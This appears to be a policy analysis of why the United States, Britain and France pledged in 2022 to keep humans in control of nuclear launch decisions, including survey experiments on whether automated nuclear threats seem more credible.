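Many non-nuclear states came to New York wanting disarmament, but the three governments had little to offer. Risk reduction was easier, and people had asked for it. The Arms Control Association's *States Prepare for Nonproliferation Conference* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, urged the nuclear-weapon states in a speech on 2 June to agree to risk-reduction measures. In the joint paper, the three governments noted "with interest" the ideas of the Stockholm Initiative and two similar groups.

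Among their other offers, the three states recognised in the U.S. State Department's *P3 Joint Statement on Security Assurances* (2022) that non-nuclear parties had a "legitimate interest" in promises that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. NTI had imagined a similar exchange the year before, in a draft that paired commitments by the nuclear states with sentences from the other parties welcoming those commitments.

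Scheinman's remarks in September suggest that the American delegation cared about risk reduction. When an audience member asked him what the most important loss from the conference's failure was, he put risk reduction first. He said the three governments had worked on it with Sweden, Japan, New Zealand and Ireland, and that most parties had supported the result. The United States disagreed seriously with New Zealand and Ireland over disarmament, so risk reduction was one of the few subjects on which they could still agree on a text.

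Human control was at best a small part of what the three governments offered the conference. Scheinman spoke of confidence-building, openness and better communication, but did not mention human control. The non-nuclear states had pressed for lower alert levels and ways to measure progress, and the conference president left human control out of the final draft. The British strategy and the NPR were not written for the conference. The wish to bring something to New York explains why the three governments published a list of practices three days before the opening. It does little to explain why the list included item vii, on human control, except that the list needed entries and all three governments could agree to this one.

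### Worry about AI

Concern about automation best explains why the three states made a promise about human authority over nuclear use, since many other promises could have embarrassed Russia or pleased non-nuclear states.

The evidence is clearest in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence put its promise in a section on AI and deterrence that also warned about escalation at machine speed. In the US, Jenkins asked in her June speech how armed forces could use AI responsibly, whether AI-enabled weapons should be able to attack without a person's approval, and how AI would affect strategic stability. She said her office thought about such questions "daily". A month earlier she had visited Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to learn how it used AI.

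Jenkins did not answer these questions, and she discussed AI and the NPT in separate parts of the speech. Still, she was in charge of American arms control, and she was already thinking about AI and nuclear stability a few weeks before the joint paper appeared.

The modernisation of NC3 gave governments a practical reason to think about human control. Saltini lists the need to replace old command systems among the pressures that could lead nuclear states to adopt AI quickly, along with the hope of military advantage and the fear of falling behind. A promise about human control is most useful while engineers are still deciding what to automate. But none of the three governments gave this as its reason. The State Department's arms control bureau paid for Saltini's project, which shows official interest in the question, but Saltini published the results in November 2023, so they are weak evidence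 of motives in 2022.

Neither the joint paper nor the NPR mentions AI, which is the main objection to the view that worry about AI prompted them. A government worried about a technology usually names it, as Britain did. The NPR includes plans for new "decision support technology" for NC3, but these are in a different chapter from the promise, and the NPR does not connect the two.

That objection is serious but not decisive. The phrase "in the loop" comes from debates about automation, and promising to keep humans involved makes little sense unless somebody has considered removing them. The AI Commission had also asked for such a promise in this document. Some concern about automation therefore probably influenced all three texts, even if only the British ministry was thinking mainly of modern AI.

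### A promise for others to copy

The AI Commission had wanted the United States to state its policy and then seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Britain came closest to following that advice when it "strongly" encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar promise. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry urged other countries to publish their approach to military AI because such declarations are "an important aid to understanding, scrutiny and dialogue".

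American officials were using the same method for anti-satellite weapons. Jenkins argued in June that traditional treaties were not the only way to reduce risk and that governments should also try codes of conduct and "best practices". Her example was a recent American promise not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The United States had made the promise alone and was encouraging others to do the same, to establish "a new norm of responsible behavior". The joint paper's title refers to practices for nuclear-weapon states in general, and Blinken said that every responsible nuclear-weapon state should follow them.

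The wording of the joint paper counts against this explanation. The three governments called on other states to stop nuclear testing, asked them to "join" in halting the production of fissile material for weapons, and encouraged them to be equally open about nuclear policy. Item vii contains no such request, and the Department of Defense made none in October. The joint paper also opens by denouncing Russia, which would be an unlikely choice for governments that mainly wanted Russia's agreement.

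A public appeal to China and Russia may have looked pointless in 2022. Jenkins said the United States had no formal dialogue with China on limiting nuclear weapons, and the Department of Defense complained in the Nuclear Posture Review of "little progress" with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management. When the United States appealed publicly to China and Russia in May 2024, it used the three 2022 promises as its example. This shows the promises were useful for building a norm, but officials could have noticed that only afterwards. Britain stated that setting an example was one of its aims. It was probably a secondary aim for the United States, and there is no separate evidence for France.

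### Defending the missiles on alert

The NPR defends keeping land-based missiles ready to fire, and ends that defence by promising to keep a human in the loop. The promise was meant to reassure readers who feared a launch on a false alarm.

This is the best explanation for the position of the American sentence. Item v of the joint paper, on giving leaders "sufficient time", offers similar reassurance, and the three governments placed it close to the promise of human control. Washington probably supplied the wording, so the American argument about alert levels may have shaped the joint text too.

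The dispute over American alert levels is much older than 2022, so it cannot explain the date. It is also a weak explanation for the British and French statements. Britain, which made its promise first, normally keeps its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire, and France has no land-based missiles to defend.

The promise is also a weak defence of the posture. Critics mainly fear that a president will make a terrible decision within minutes because of bad information. Such a decision would be consistent with the promise, since the president is a human in the loop. The promise does rule out something worse, a machine that launches by itself, but hardly any of the critics had accused the United States of planning one.

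### A cheap promise

All three governments could make their promises without changing any systems. In the joint paper, they described item vii as "consistent with long-standing policy". Britain made its promise in a sentence that also allowed for AI in its strategic systems. No one would inspect their systems, and each government could judge for itself which actions were critical.

The statements also allowed the uses of AI that governments most wanted. According to Saltini, all five nuclear-weapon states see value in AI for following events, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. Item vii and the NPR require people to stay involved in the critical parts of that work, but they do not forbid using AI for it. Su and colleagues expect the prospect of a strategic advantage to keep pushing states to use more AI in their command systems, even as those states discuss human control.

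The commitment required little of the three governments, which explains much of its wording and how allies with different forces could agree on one sentence. Words such as "critical" and "regardless of any use" let them promise human control without giving up software they might want later.

The promise required little of the three states, so a modest motive could be enough for making it. If item vii had required the United States to take missiles off alert, a wish to look better than Russia would hardly have been enough. But this does not explain why they wanted to say anything, since the promise would have required about as little in 2012, and nobody made it then.

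### What an automated threat might be worth

The promises may still have a less obvious drawback, because a government that keeps humans in control gives up a way of making its threats more believable. The argument goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

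If both sides can retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the other side may not believe it. A computer programmed to launch automatically would do so anyway. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people therefore take an automated threat more seriously.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops there. In one version, Putin kept the decision whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.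 Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance and ran the experiment three times.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 per cent either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | Same direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
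| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin, depending on the version. The automated version stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for the second experiment because it might have exaggerated the difference, and the effect on support for defying the threat became less certain.

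Puzzlingly, the politicians thought Russia equally likely to use a nuclear weapon in both cases, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with a machine. They may also have expected voters to forgive a retreat more readily because the threat was unprecedented. The experiment did not test either idea.

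These results suggest, but do not show, that automation would work in a real crisis. The sample of politicians was small, and each read both versions, which makes small differences easier to detect but may have encouraged them to treat the two cases differently. More importantly, the participants knew from the scenario that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that, and the enemy might suspect a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the threat works only if the target finds the claim at least somewhat believable.

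If the effect is real, the United States probably gives up more than Britain or France. It threatens to use nuclear weapons on behalf of many allies, in some cases even after a non-nuclear attack, although its own cities could be destroyed in return. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might make that kind of threat more credible too, but they leave the question to future research. They do not recommend building such a system, because of the danger of accidents and the ethics of handing the decision to a machine. An American president would also have to give up the choice when it mattered most. Governments have clear reasons to forgo this advantage, and nothing suggests that officials weighed it in 2022.

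The findings matter more for the hope that Russia would follow the Western example. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a country like Russia might automate its threats to keep NATO from defending an ally it had attacked. The AI Commission had expected mutual promises to be stabilising because it thought states would automate mainly out of fear that others might. But a government that wants to take territory might find automation most useful when its opponents have promised to keep humans in charge, because those humans can still back down.
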